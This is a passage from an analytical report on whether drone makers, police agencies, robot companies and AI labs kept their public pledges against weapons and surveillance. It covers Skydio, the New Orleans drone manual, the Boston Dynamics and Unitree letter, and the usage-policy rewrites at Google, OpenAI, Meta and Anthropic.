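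Bry and EFF both want governments to decide, but they differ over what a company should do in the meantime. Bry's position is more persuasive for the Army, which has detailed rules on lethal force and a chain of command that ends with elected politicians. It is weaker for a police force in a city whose council has never discussed armed drones, because the company's refusal may be the only thing that gives the council time to discuss them.

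Skydio's no-weapons pledge counts as reversed because its chief executive, Adam Bry, publicly disowned in an interview the idea that the company would enforce it against the military. Skydio's website still displayed the pledge in late November 2026, five months after the interview. The same sentence on the website commits Skydio to oppose fully autonomous lethal weapons, and Bry did not retract that part. DroneXL noted that a human operator released the grenades in the Army's tests.

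### Axon becomes the gatekeeper

On 5 November 2026 Axon announced it would invest a further $1.2 billion in Skydio. The deal values Skydio at $5.2 billion before the new money and adds about 20 per cent to Axon's fully diluted ownership, a measure that counts shares the company has promised but not yet issued. Axon will pay in cash and its own stock, and part of the money will go to existing shareholders. The transactions should close in late 2026 and early 2027, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026).

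Axon and Skydio had considered a full acquisition and decided against it. Axon will instead take a non-voting minority stake, and Skydio will keep control of its defence business (Page, 2026, *Axon invests $1.2B in Skydio after companies reject acquisition*). Axon will be the only distributor of Skydio drones to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada.

Axon therefore cannot decide by vote whether Skydio arms its drones, but it will have influence through the sales channel. An American police chief who wants a Skydio drone will have to buy it from Axon, which makes Tasers and in 2022 announced, then paused, a drone to carry one. If police chiefs start to ask for drones with less-lethal weapons, which incapacitate without killing, Axon will hear the request first and will have the product to meet it. Skydio could still refuse, but it would be refusing one of its largest investors,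 which is also its only route to the police market in two countries.

Demand for armed drones already exists. Campus Guardian Angel planned pilot programmes for the autumn of 2026 in schools in Georgia and Florida, with drones that can crash into an attacker or spray an irritant. EFF doubts that the drones would work outside demonstrations against stationary mannequins, and fears that they will make armed drones seem normal in other kinds of policing.

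### BRINC, which started with a weapon

BRINC, a Seattle company that competes with Skydio for police customers, promoted an armed drone before it ruled out weapons. In 2018 its founder, Blake Resnick, then a teenager, made a promotional video of a drone that used a Taser on an actor playing a migrant at the Mexican border. When the video surfaced in 2021, Resnick called it immature and deeply regrettable, and said the company had never sold the drone. By then BRINC had published a list of values that included never building technology designed to hurt or kill.

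BRINC's promise covers more than Skydio's. A Taser or a pepper-spray canister is designed to hurt, so BRINC could not easily fit one to a drone and maintain that it was not a weapon. But the promise depends on what a device is designed for. BRINC sells a drone with an attachment that breaks windows, which could injure someone on the other side of the glass without contradicting the promise.

BRINC's pledge counts as held, but the evidence is thin. When EFF surveyed the companies moving towards armed drones in June 2026, it discussed Skydio, Axon and Campus Guardian Angel but not BRINC. If keeping the promise costs it sales, BRINC has less other business to rely on than Skydio, because it sells mainly to police and other emergency services, while Skydio's drones also inspect power lines. Axon's rival Motorola Solutions has been an investor in BRINC since 2025. If Axon ever put a Taser on a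 Skydio drone, BRINC would probably come under pressure to arm its own drones before any other manufacturer did.

### The New Orleans manual

Police agencies also make "never" pledges, often in the operating manuals that tell officers how they may use a piece of equipment. An agency can usually rewrite its manual on its own, just as a company can rewrite its usage policy.

The New Orleans Police Department's drone manual, first published in February 2024, stated that the aircraft "shall not be equipped with weapons of any kind". In 2026 the department wanted money for more Skydio drones. At a public meeting on 16 April, Councilman Freddie King asked whether any drones in the French Quarter carried weapons, and a police captain said no. On 24 June the council voted 4–3 to spend $250,000 on a docking station and a programme that sends drones to emergency calls. The department had assured the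 council that the drones would be unarmed and would not use facial recognition.

Around the time of that vote, the department's website carried a different manual, dated 21 June. It allowed weapons on drones if the superintendent, the head of the department, approved them in writing. A local activist group, Eye on Surveillance, noticed the new wording and began calling council members. The manual disappeared from the website on 30 June. Its replacement, dated 1 July, forbids "weapons or hazardous materials of any kind", a broader ban than the 2024 rule.

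The department told the news site 404 Media that the earlier versions were drafts for review and that it was not arming drones and would not do so. It did not answer questions about how or why a draft had been posted on its public website. The chronology comes from 404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones*.

The explanation may be true, since agencies do circulate drafts and somebody may have uploaded the wrong file. But someone still wrote this draft, which replaced a flat prohibition with a rule that let a single official give permission, in the same week that the department was promising the council unarmed drones. The explanation is also less plausible for the first manual, which the department published in 2024 as its operating rules and left in force for two years.

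The pledge counts as kept, because no armed drone is known to have flown and the current rule is stricter than the original. Much of this was luck, since the draft might have become policy without any announcement if the activists had not compared the two texts. The department had also worked for two years with a private camera network that gave officers live facial recognition, until the Washington Post exposed the arrangement in 2025, so the lack of reported armed flights is weaker evidence in New Orleans than it would be elsewhere.

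### What New York and Los Angeles first allowed

The police drone programmes in America's two largest cities began with bans and lists of permitted uses. Both still ban weapons, but their lists of permitted uses have grown.

| Police force | First rules | Later additions | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 2018: searches, crash and crime scenes, hazardous materials, hostage situations, large events; no weapons, no routine patrol | 2023: complaints about large parties; 2024: drones sent ahead of officers to emergency calls | Weapons: held. Limits on use: narrowed |
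| Los Angeles | 2017: a one-year trial for the SWAT team, in situations such as hostage-taking and bomb threats; no weapons, no facial recognition | 2019: permanent programme; 2025: a much wider range of emergency calls | Weapons: held. Limits on use: narrowed |

New York's police department started with 14 drones and a promise not to use them for warrantless surveillance. The fleet passed 100 after the department announced its programme for emergency calls in 2024, according to Privacy International. For Labor Day weekend in 2023, police had already said they would send drones to look at large backyard parties if neighbours complained. Such flights aren't strictly routine patrols, because they follow a complaint, but few New Yorkers who heard the department describe hostage situations and chemical spills in 2018 would have expected them.

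The drone flights over the "No Kings" protests are harder to classify. They contradict what Bry said about surveillance, but the department's own list of permitted uses had included large events from the beginning, as well as other situations approved by its highest uniformed officer. The police hardly needed to break their promise, because they had worded it broadly enough to allow the use that civil liberties groups feared most.

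Los Angeles's rules were less flexible than New York's, so the city had to change them openly. The Police Commission, a civilian board that oversees the department, approved the trial in 2017 over loud protests and voted again on each expansion, so residents who wanted to object knew when to attend. The result is still similar to New York's, and at each step the department could cite the previous one as proof that nothing bad had happened.

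Bans on weapons have faced less pressure than limits on use, so it is too early to conclude that they are sturdier. Police had strong reasons to extend the list of uses, because drones often reach a scene before officers do, manufacturers gave many away, and finding a missing child makes for good publicity. But hardly anyone has yet offered an American police force an armed drone that it could legally fly, so the gain from breaking the weapons promise, G, has stayed near zero.

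### San Francisco's robot vote

In San Francisco, police did ask for the power to kill with a machine. In 2022 a new state law required the city's police to get approval for their military-style equipment, including about a dozen working ground robots used mostly to inspect bombs. Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's legislature, the Board of Supervisors, added a sentence to the draft policy that barred using robots as force against any person. The police crossed it out and substituted a rule that allowed deadly force by robot when lives were in imminent danger and no other option would work as well.

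The department said it had no plans to put guns on robots. It envisioned using a robot to carry an explosive charge to a gunman whom officers could not safely approach. Dallas police had killed a man that way in 2016, after he shot five officers dead. On 29 November 2022 the supervisors approved the policy by 8 votes to 3, with an amendment that allowed only a few senior officers to make the decision.

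The vote made news around the world. Protesters gathered at City Hall, the three dissenting supervisors joined them, and Gordon Mar, one of the eight who had voted in favour, said publicly that he regretted his vote. On 6 December the board reversed itself and barred the police from using robots for deadly force. It also sent the question back to a committee, so the board could still allow a narrower use later.

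San Francisco's ban counts as held because EFF still treated it as a precedent for other cities in June 2026, though it is a legislators' rule rather than a police promise. The city's permission had lasted a week. In New Orleans, the draft that allowed armed drones had been dropped nine days after its cover date. Both texts were dropped soon after outsiders objected, but San Francisco's supervisors had debated theirs in public, while an activist group had to find the change in New Orleans.

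## Military robots: promising what buyers will not do

When American soldiers fitted grenades to Skydio's drones, the company had to decide whether its promise also applied to its customers. Six robotics companies had already addressed that question in an October 2022 open letter against arming robots. Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the four-legged robot Spot, led the group. The others were Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics, a Chinese company that sells robot dogs for a small fraction of Spot's price.

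A company can keep a promise not to arm its own robots by instructing its staff, but a promise to stop customers from arming them depends on people it doesn't employ and usually can't observe. It may never learn of a breach, and if it does, the buyer will already have paid. It also has a reason not to look closely, because if it doesn't ask, it keeps the sale and can truthfully say that it knew nothing.

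The promise also gets harder to keep as the business grows. In 2024 Boston Dynamics' founder, Marc Raibert, said there were about 1,500 Spots in the world, according to AOL's *Meet the Chinese army's latest weapon*. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending up with a weapon on its back, the chance that none of them would is about 22 per cent. For a company that had sold 10,000 robots with the same risk per robot, it would be practically nil.

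### What the six companies promised

The promises in the letter "General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized" vary considerably in strength, although its title sounds like a rule for everyone. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) printed the promises in full.

The firmest pledge is that the signatories themselves will not weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they develop for them. But this wording does not cover robots designed for an army from the start. *Robotics industry takes a stand*, a response by the Stop Killer Robots coalition, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, pointed out that the signatories could still work with armies and police on other kinds of robots.

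They also promised not to "support others" in arming the robots. Helping an army mount a rifle would clearly break this promise, and repairing a robot that the company knows is armed probably would too. Selling a robot to someone who arms it later probably would not. The signatories asked more of the rest of the industry, urging it not to "enable" the attachment of weapons either. A company could enable it simply by selling a robot with a convenient place for a gun.

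The only promise that covers buyers before a sale is that the companies will carefully review what customers intend to do with the robots "when possible", and each company decides for itself what is possible. The companies also pledged to "explore" technical features that might reduce the risk, but this does not commit them to building any.

Finally, the companies wrote that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use for defence and law enforcement. This exception lets the signatories keep their military customers and avoid condemning missiles. It doesn't quite permit an army to arm a Spot, but the companies gave no cutoff date for "existing", so a government that already owns armed robot dogs could argue that they now qualify.

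The signatories were more concerned about amateurs than armies. Boston Dynamics' chief executive at the time, Robert Playter, told Axios that he was worried about "makeshift efforts by individuals" to arm robots they had bought. According to *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots* (Crowe, 2022), videos of such efforts had spread widely that year, and some showed the signatories' robots. The companies conceded that their commitment alone was not enough and asked lawmakers to prohibit misuse.

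### How a maker can enforce the promise

A maker can first try to prevent misuse by screening buyers before the sale. Boston Dynamics checks every order against the US government's lists of banned buyers, according to its *FAQ*. Those lists catch sanctioned companies but not lawful buyers with bad plans. In 2021 the art collective MSCHF strapped a paintball gun to a Spot robot and let the internet control it. Boston Dynamics said MSCHF had duped it about what the robot was for, The Daily Dot reported. Screening also fails when an honest buyer later changes plans, or when somebody else makes the sale. Boston Dynamics' owner, Hyundai, wants to sell robot dogs through its car dealerships, according to TechSpot's *Boston Dynamics' Spot robot dogs could soon be working with ICE* (2026), and car salespeople may not be well suited to vetting customers' intentions.

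The sales contract is the next safeguard. In the December 2025 version of Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale*, buyers agree not to use the robot to harm or intimidate anyone, "as a weapon, or to enable any weapon". A buyer who does so loses the warranty, has to cover claims from people the robot injures, and cannot rely on the contract's cap on damages. But Boston Dynamics would have to discover the breach and choose to sue its customer. The contract also includes a warning that buyers break the rule "at your own risk", which protects Boston Dynamics from lawsuits more than it protects bystanders.

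American police must also publish a policy on how they will use Spot before their first one arrives. The policy should cover weapons, among other subjects. This is a good time to enforce a rule because the company still has the robot and outsiders can see whether the policy exists.

After a breach, the maker can withdraw its support and software. In 2020 Boston Dynamics said it could refuse repairs and decline to renew a customer's licence, which would eventually deactivate the robot, according to NDTV. Under its current, stricter terms, the software licence ends automatically when a customer uses Spot as a weapon, and the company may disable the robot at once. To do so, it must first learn of the misuse. The company may read performance data from its robots, but the reasons it gives are repairs and product improvement, not monitoring customers. A robot that an army keeps off the internet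 may send no data and receive no shutdown command.

A technical lock would not depend on detection but is difficult to design. General-purpose robots sell partly because customers can attach things to them. If a rifle has its own radio-controlled trigger, the robot's software can detect only the extra weight. A maker could block every attachment it had not approved, but it would then lose researchers who build their own sensors. Boston Dynamics' terms mention disabling a robot after misuse but do not mention any feature that would prevent the misuse.

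Resale weakens all of these methods. Buyers own their Spots from delivery, and the terms allow resale. A university that bought one at a discount, for example, may sell it to a non-academic buyer after two years. The second owner has signed nothing, and Boston Dynamics has not asked how they plan to use the robot. They need a new software licence because the original is not transferable, but this gives the company control only if the robot stops running without one. Leasing partly solves the problem, since the maker still owns the robot and can ask for it back. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023) lists prohibited uses and sets rules for returning the robot.

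### Boston Dynamics under Hyundai

Boston Dynamics has military customers, "but only in non-weaponized applications", according to its FAQ. No armed Spot has been publicly reported since the letter, so its pledge counts as held.

Keeping the pledge has probably cost Boston Dynamics little, because it had banned weapons since Spot went on sale in 2020 and it earns its money elsewhere. *How Boston Dynamics is turning robots into a real business* (Estrada, 2026) describes a company with paying customers for Spot and an owner whose backing could help it mass-produce its humanoid robot, Atlas. The company is preparing to manufacture humanoids on a large scale, many of them for industrial work at Hyundai, according to *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout* (Pearl, 2026). With that much factory work ahead, it has little to gain from selling armed robots.

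Boston Dynamics' owner, Hyundai, is a more likely source of trouble. Hyundai bought 80 per cent of the company in 2021 and has since acquired the rest, according to Carscoops' *Hyundai Now Fully Owns The Robot Maker* (2026). Another Hyundai company, Hyundai Rotem, makes military equipment. Stop Killer Robots noted in 2022 that Rotem was developing an armed walking robot for counter-terrorism and had described another military robot, with legs and wheels, as "based on Spot". Neither Hyundai nor Rotem signed the letter. If Boston Dynamics' engineers helped Rotem build an armed robot, they would break the promise not to support others in arming robots. There is no public evidence that they have, but Boston Dynamics no longer has an outside shareholder who might object if Hyundai asked them to.

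A sale to the US immigration agency, ICE, may test a different part of the terms. In August 2026 TechSpot reported on an official notice that ICE might buy Spots and accessories for $1 million to $2 million. The notice lists inspection and hazard assessment as uses, and a senior official told NBC News that the robots would not make arrests. An unarmed Spot would not breach the letter, but buyers also agree not to intimidate anyone with the robot. Boston Dynamics may have to decide whether sending one to a family's front door counts as intimidation.

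### Unitree's robots in armed hands

Unitree had a warning that its robots could be armed before it signed the pledge. In August 2022, a robot that closely resembled its Go1 appeared with a rocket launcher at an arms fair near Moscow. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report* (2022), co-founder Chen Li said that Unitree supported no military applications, and the company said that it could not trace the robot and blamed resellers. Less than two months later, Unitree promised to review its customers' intentions "when possible".

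Several armed uses followed. The table draws on a 2025 investigation by Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks; The Wire China's *While Politicians Fret, Unitree Is Selling Robots Across America*; and, for the first entry, the Wikipedia article *Unitree Robotics*.

| When | What happened | Who used the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | A Go1 carried an anti-tank rocket launcher in training in California | US Marines |
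| May 2024 | Chinese state television showed a Unitree robot firing a rifle during an exercise with Cambodia | Chinese army |
| April 2025 | A propaganda video showed a Go2 hitting a target with an automatic rifle | Chinese army |
| July 2025 | Two Unitree robots, one with a rifle and one with a rocket launcher, took part in a drill at a college in Chongqing | Students, teachers and a military training team |

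Video is not always reliable evidence. The German broadcaster DW found that a widely shared clip of Chinese robot soldiers was AI-generated. But the Chinese footage in the table came from the army, state television and the college, none of which had an obvious reason to embarrass Unitree.

These cases do not show that Unitree fitted a weapon or sold a robot to the Chinese army, and Kharon could not establish how the army got the robots. Duke Huang, Unitree's marketing manager, said the company had learned of one such video from the internet, "just like everyone else". He added that it could not control what buyers did but was thinking about how to prohibit military use, according to *China's robotic dogs still a novelty to most*. ThreatBeat's *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies Into Military Suppliers* reports that in August 2025 the company said third parties had made all the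 military modifications.

Unitree went further, telling The Wire China that it had no business with military-affiliated parties. That is hard to accept, because The Wire China found that the US Army had earmarked more than $60,000 since 2023 for four Unitree robots, through American distributors. The statement may be literally true if sales through distributors don't count, but then it leaves out the way Unitree sells its robots in the United States.

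Unitree's sales in China are more damaging. Kharon examined Chinese procurement records and found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers hold licences for classified defence work. One was North University of China, known for weapons research. In documents from December 2022, two months after the letter, the university listed the purpose of its Unitree purchase as "weapon science and technology". A reseller may have handled the order without Unitree ever seeing those documents. Otherwise, Unitree either did not review the university's intended use or reviewed it and made the sale anyway.

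Unitree's conditions of use are also weaker than Boston Dynamics'. On its shop's website, the company asks users not to use its robot dogs for military purposes "that jeopardize national security and interests". A Chinese army exercise is unlikely to jeopardize China's national security, so the clause seems not to restrict the army, the customer that has armed the robots most often. Another clause prohibits unauthorised modification, which should cover adding a gun mount, but the only stated consequence is that Unitree accepts no responsibility for the damage. Unitree also reserves the final right to interpret the document.

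Unitree would find it difficult to enforce stricter terms even if it wanted to. Government money rescued it from possible collapse in 2017, and state-affiliated funds have invested in it since. In March 2025, China restricted what people may publish about its military. Austin Wang, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Kharon that Unitree could not legally disclose what it knew about the army's use of its robots. Outsiders therefore cannot test the company's denials.

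American sanctions have not given Unitree much reason to vet its customers more carefully. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of companies that it says support China's military (Stan, 2026, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*). In July American regulators barred new foreign-made models of advanced robots from the US market. Unitree warned investors that it might be unable to sell future models there (Ma, 2026, *China’s Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*). That could hurt the company, since about half of its sales come from abroad. But the July rule applies to foreign robots in general, so Unitree could not have escaped it by vetting its customers.

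### The other four signatories

There appears to be no public evidence of armed use of robots from Agility, ANYbotics, Clearpath or Open Robotics, so their pledges count as kept. However, far fewer people have investigated these companies' customers than Unitree's.

Two of the signatories soon had new owners that had not signed the letter. Rockwell Automation, an American maker of factory equipment, bought Clearpath in 2023. Intrinsic, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, bought the commercial arm of Open Robotics two months after the letter.

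Open Robotics had spent part of the previous year considering how its work might harm society, according to Scott in *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, but it had the least power to control its users. Its best-known product, the Robot Operating System, is free software that anyone may download, alter and use for any purpose. The company has no buyers to screen and no licence to withdraw, so it could promise only not to build weapons itself and not to help people who do.

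| Signatory | Armed use by buyers since the letter | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Dynamics | None known | Held |
| Unitree | By US Marines within about a year, then repeatedly by the Chinese army | Bypassed |
| Agility | None known; little scrutiny | Held |
| ANYbotics | None known; little scrutiny | Held |
| Clearpath | None known; little scrutiny | Held |
| Open Robotics | None known; users of free software are hard to trace | Held |

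"Bypassed" is a lenient description of Unitree's record. If it turns out that the company knew what North University wanted the robots for, then it broke the promise itself.

### Ghost Robotics and the supply of armed robots

Ghost Robotics, a Philadelphia company, did not sign. Its robot dog, the Vision 60, had appeared with a purpose-built gun in 2021, and by 2023 the US Army had confirmed that it was exploring uses for such a system, according to AOL. Jiren Parikh, then Ghost's chief executive, said the company would not tell government customers how to use its robots. It restricted only who could buy them, selling to the United States and allied governments.

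Ghost's limit is easier to keep than the letter's because it concerns Ghost's own sales, and Ghost never promised to prevent armed use. The company knows which government it is selling to, but it would struggle to know what a platoon does with the robot a year later.

The letter seems to have affected who supplied armed robots more than whether armies could get them. Boston Dynamics had refused to allow weapons since 2020, and Ghost's gun-carrying robot came a year before the letter. An army that wanted an armed robot dog could still go to Ghost after the letter. The technology was also hard to confine. Gavin Kenneally, who now runs Ghost, told Reuters that US Army-financed research he had worked on became the basis of Unitree's first robot to sell in any numbers (Martina, 2026, *How US military funding propelled China’s robot dogs*).

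Boston Dynamics' refusal may still have had some effect. It has apparently kept weapons off some 1,500 capable robots, and it leaves armies with fewer suppliers. The size of the effect is unclear while demand is low. Analysts told Kharon that robot dogs probably have limited use in battle for now, and most known armed examples come from exercises and demonstrations.

Price may matter more than any pledge. Police in Topeka, Kansas, paid $5,360 for their first Unitree robot because they could not afford a better one, The Wire China reported, while Los Angeles acquired a Spot for $277,918. Ghost's Vision 60 costs around $160,000 (Steinberg, 2026, *Philly's Robot Dogs Are Here. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*). Unitree's cheapest robot dog costs $1,600 and is available on Amazon. The letter was chiefly meant to stop amateurs from arming robots, but an amateur can buy one far more easily from Unitree,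 which signed it, than from Ghost, which didn't.

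## How AI labs rewrote their published usage policies

Unitree's promise failed because other people armed its robots, but an AI lab can remove a promise itself by editing the page where it was published. Some of these pages are statements of principle about what the lab itself will build, and others are usage policies for its customers. Between January 2024 and February 2026, Google, Meta, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) each loosened at least one of these limits. Some deleted a ban, while others kept the ban but exempted particular customers.

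### Google's four exclusions

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Below seven general objectives came a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue". Google promised not to design or deploy AI in four areas:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
- weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
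- surveillance that breaks international norms
- technologies built for ends that conflict with established principles of international law and human rights

The first item was weaker than the heading above it, because it let Google proceed despite a material risk of harm if Google believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The other three had no such exception, but their terms were narrow. The weapons item depended on a technology's "principal purpose or implementation", so it didn't cover an ordinary cloud service sold to an army. Google openly said it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

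On the same day, Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, described the limit more broadly. *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* (Greene, 2018) said that Google "will not support the use of AI for weaponized systems" and would therefore give up certain types of government contract.

### The text of February 2025

On 4 February 2025, Google replaced its 2018 principles with three new ones: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The table compares each of the old exclusions with the closest passage in the new *AI Principles*.

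| Excluded in 2018 | Closest passage in 2025 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | Google will develop and deploy AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks | The balancing test remains, without a list of bans beside it |
| Weapons | None | Google deleted the ban |
| Surveillance that violates international norms | A general aim of "promoting privacy and security" | Google deleted the ban |
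| Technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | Oversight and due diligence to align with "user goals, social responsibility", international law and human rights | A ban became one aim among several |

The last row is easy to misread because both versions contain the words "international law and human rights." In 2018 Google used them to define products it would refuse to make, but in 2025 it lists them as something its oversight should take into account, along with the goals of the user, who may be an army. Google does not explain which should prevail if the user's goals conflict with international law or human rights.

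A ban and a balancing test can lead to the same decisions for years and then to different ones. Suppose a customer wants software that picks out people for a drone to fire at. Under the 2018 text, an employee could object that this was a weapon, and Google only had to decide whether it was. Under the 2025 text, the employee has to argue that the harm is too great to be justified by the benefits, which might include saving the lives of the customer's own soldiers. Google estimates both, often from information that outsiders don't have. The test becomes easier to pass as the customer's case for the project gets stronger, which is also when Google faces the most pressure to accept.

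Google announced the new principles but not that it had deleted its list of exclusions. Google's *Responsible AI*, the post that introduced the principles, first covers an annual report and a safety framework, then explains that Google is "updating" its principles to focus on three tenets, without mentioning weapons or surveillance. When the news agency AFP asked about the missing promises, a spokesperson referred it to the same post, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Someone who read only the new page would not learn that Google had ever had a list of exclusions.

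The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, objected in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025) that the new language was too vague to limit anything, and urged Google to honour its earlier commitments. Google has not restored those commitments. In its February 2026 report on responsible AI, Google (2026) wrote that the principles as updated in 2025 still guided its work.

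### Google's reasons

The post, by Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika, gives two main reasons. AI had become a general-purpose technology, almost as pervasive as mobile phones. There was also a global competition for leadership in AI, and they believed democracies should lead, with companies and governments working together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". Days later, Hassabis gave a further reason, reported in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). Only a few companies had such technology in 2018, he said, but now there were many models, Chinese and Western, open and proprietary, and much of the technology was "commoditized".

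The first reason does not explain the deletion well. The weapons ban covered only technology whose main purpose was to injure people, so it never applied to general-purpose models. Hassabis's examples of useful government work, defences against cyber and biological attacks, did not require any change either. Google had named cybersecurity in 2018 as work it would continue.

If an army can get a similar model elsewhere, Google's refusal achieves less. But the army also needs Google less, which weakens the argument that Google should supply it.

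Competition among nations is the reason most relevant to weapons. Neither the post nor Hassabis argued outright that a company able to build AI weapons is partly responsible if it refuses and a democracy loses a war for lack of them. He told Axios that he still thought there should be no lethal autonomous weapons, but that some countries were building them anyway.

### DeepMind's older promise

The 2018 principles were already a step down for DeepMind, the London lab that Google bought in 2014, because they excluded weapons but left other military work open. TIME reported in 2024 that the lab's leaders had obtained a promise from Google that their technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes. According to *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (Turner, 2026), Hassabis has described the terms as ruling out "military or intelligence purposes".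 The accounts differ on what else the promise covered, but in both it ruled out all military use.

The 2014 promise was apparently a contract term, which should have made it stronger than a pledge on a web page. But Google had made the promise to DeepMind, which it owned after the sale, so no outsider held a right that Google would have had to buy back.

DeepMind's leaders had hoped that an independent ethics board would govern the use of their technology, but TIME reported that the board met only once and was soon replaced by Google's general principles. The lab's leaders sought more autonomy in 2021 and failed. Google merged the lab with its other AI team in 2023, and its cloud business came to sell DeepMind's technology to governments and armed forces, including Israel's defence ministry. In June 2024 DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, told worried staff that the lab would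 not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. Eight months later Google deleted its similar written promise.

In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on the 2014 terms. Hassabis said he didn't think so. "Nothing's changed about our principles," he said, adding that the fundamental thing had always been that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

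Hassabis is right that the test is old. The 2018 text contains it twice, once among the objectives and once in the first exclusion. But Google said the exclusions applied "in addition to" the objectives, so a weapon that passed the test was still forbidden. Google has since removed the exclusions, and Turner, a research scientist who left DeepMind in June 2026 over its military work, points out that Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. Moments before telling Perrigo that nothing had changed, Hassabis also told him that "we've updated things recently" because the world had become more dangerous.

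His view seems settled. TechSpot reported in 2026 that he was comfortable with Google's defence work and thought it made sense to support elected governments in areas such as cybersecurity. In August he stepped down as chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman, according to Nolan (2026).

Google cannot reword one of DeepMind's promises, because an outside nonprofit keeps the text. In 2018 DeepMind signed a public pledge, organised by the Future of Life Institute, to "neither participate in nor support" the development, production, sale or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner can therefore still hold Google to the original wording, and he argues that the 2025 revision and a 2026 Pentagon contract appear to violate it.

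### OpenAI's missing words

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, and its examples included "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new version prohibited users from harming themselves or others. It still listed developing or using weapons as an example of harm, but no longer listed "military and warfare".

OpenAI had rewritten the whole page, so the deletion was one change among many. OpenAI's (2025) policy changelog describes that day's update as making the rules clearer. A reporter noticed the deletion two days later, and The Intercept published *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). Few people had spotted the change before then, according to Palazzolo's *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*.

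OpenAI then told Army Technology that the old policy had left unclear whether it could do work like its existing project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. This complaint is fair, because "military" describes a kind of customer, and banning a customer also rules out harmless work such as processing purchase orders. But OpenAI could have solved the problem with an exception for defensive cybersecurity. Deleting the whole category also opened the way to work unrelated to the DARPA project.

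It was unclear how much military work OpenAI's new policy allowed. The company declined to tell The Intercept whether the remaining ban on harm covered all military use. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied AI since the 1970s, thought the new wording left room to support military operations as long as the work did not involve weapons, narrowly defined. She considered that distinction disingenuous because a weapon depends on the command systems around it. The old ban may also have been weaker than it looked, since OpenAI would not tell The Intercept in 2023 whether it would enforce the ban.

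OpenAI's policy later restricted national security uses again, but in a different form. A copy from autumn 2025 prohibits "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". This replaces a ban with a requirement for approval, so OpenAI can approve one agency and refuse another without changing the published policy, and outsiders cannot tell from the policy which agencies have permission.

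OpenAI has also described uses it will refuse even to approved customers. For its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, it named three red lines, one of which is directing autonomous weapons systems. Its published ban had covered all military uses in 2023 and weapons in 2024. In a separate statement of principles for national security work, OpenAI argues that democracies should not go without AI tools that their adversaries have, but concedes that powerful AI in the hands of any government risks concentrating power.

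### Exceptions for chosen customers

Meta and Anthropic kept their bans but made exceptions to them. By the time Google changed its principles, Meta already permitted some military use of its Llama models, and Anthropic could sell Claude to American military and intelligence customers through an arrangement involving Amazon and the software company Palantir, according to TechYes.

Llama's acceptable use policy prohibited military and warfare uses. In November 2024 Meta announced an exception for American defence and national security agencies and their contractors, such as Lockheed Martin. It later extended the exception to allied governments. The ban remained in the policy for everyone else, including in the version for Llama 4, released in April 2025.

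The remaining ban is nearly unenforceable. Llama is free to download, so Meta has no account to close when someone breaks the rules, just as Open Robotics has no licence to withdraw. Days before Meta's announcement, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an older Llama model for military purposes. Adam Bry's argument that restrictions hinder only those who obey them applies better here than in his own case. Before November 2024, Meta's rule probably deterred the Pentagon, whose lawyers check licences, more than it deterred the Chinese army.

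Anthropic made narrower exceptions than Meta, which had exempted a class of customer from its military ban. In June 2024 Anthropic announced that it would adjust its usage policy by contract for selected government agencies and particular purposes, such as analysing foreign intelligence. It kept its other prohibitions in force for those agencies, including its bans on disinformation campaigns, domestic surveillance and weapons design. Anthropic's refusal to go further led to its dispute with the Pentagon in 2026.

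An exception does less damage than a deletion because the ban still applies to everyone else, and the company has to decide each time whom to excuse. But an exception also makes the public policy less informative. Anyone can read that Anthropic restricts surveillance, while the contract defining what a given agency may do is usually confidential.

### A promise that depended on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers what the company itself builds. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause the training of more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures fell short of what the policy required for those models. The commitment did not depend on what other labs did.

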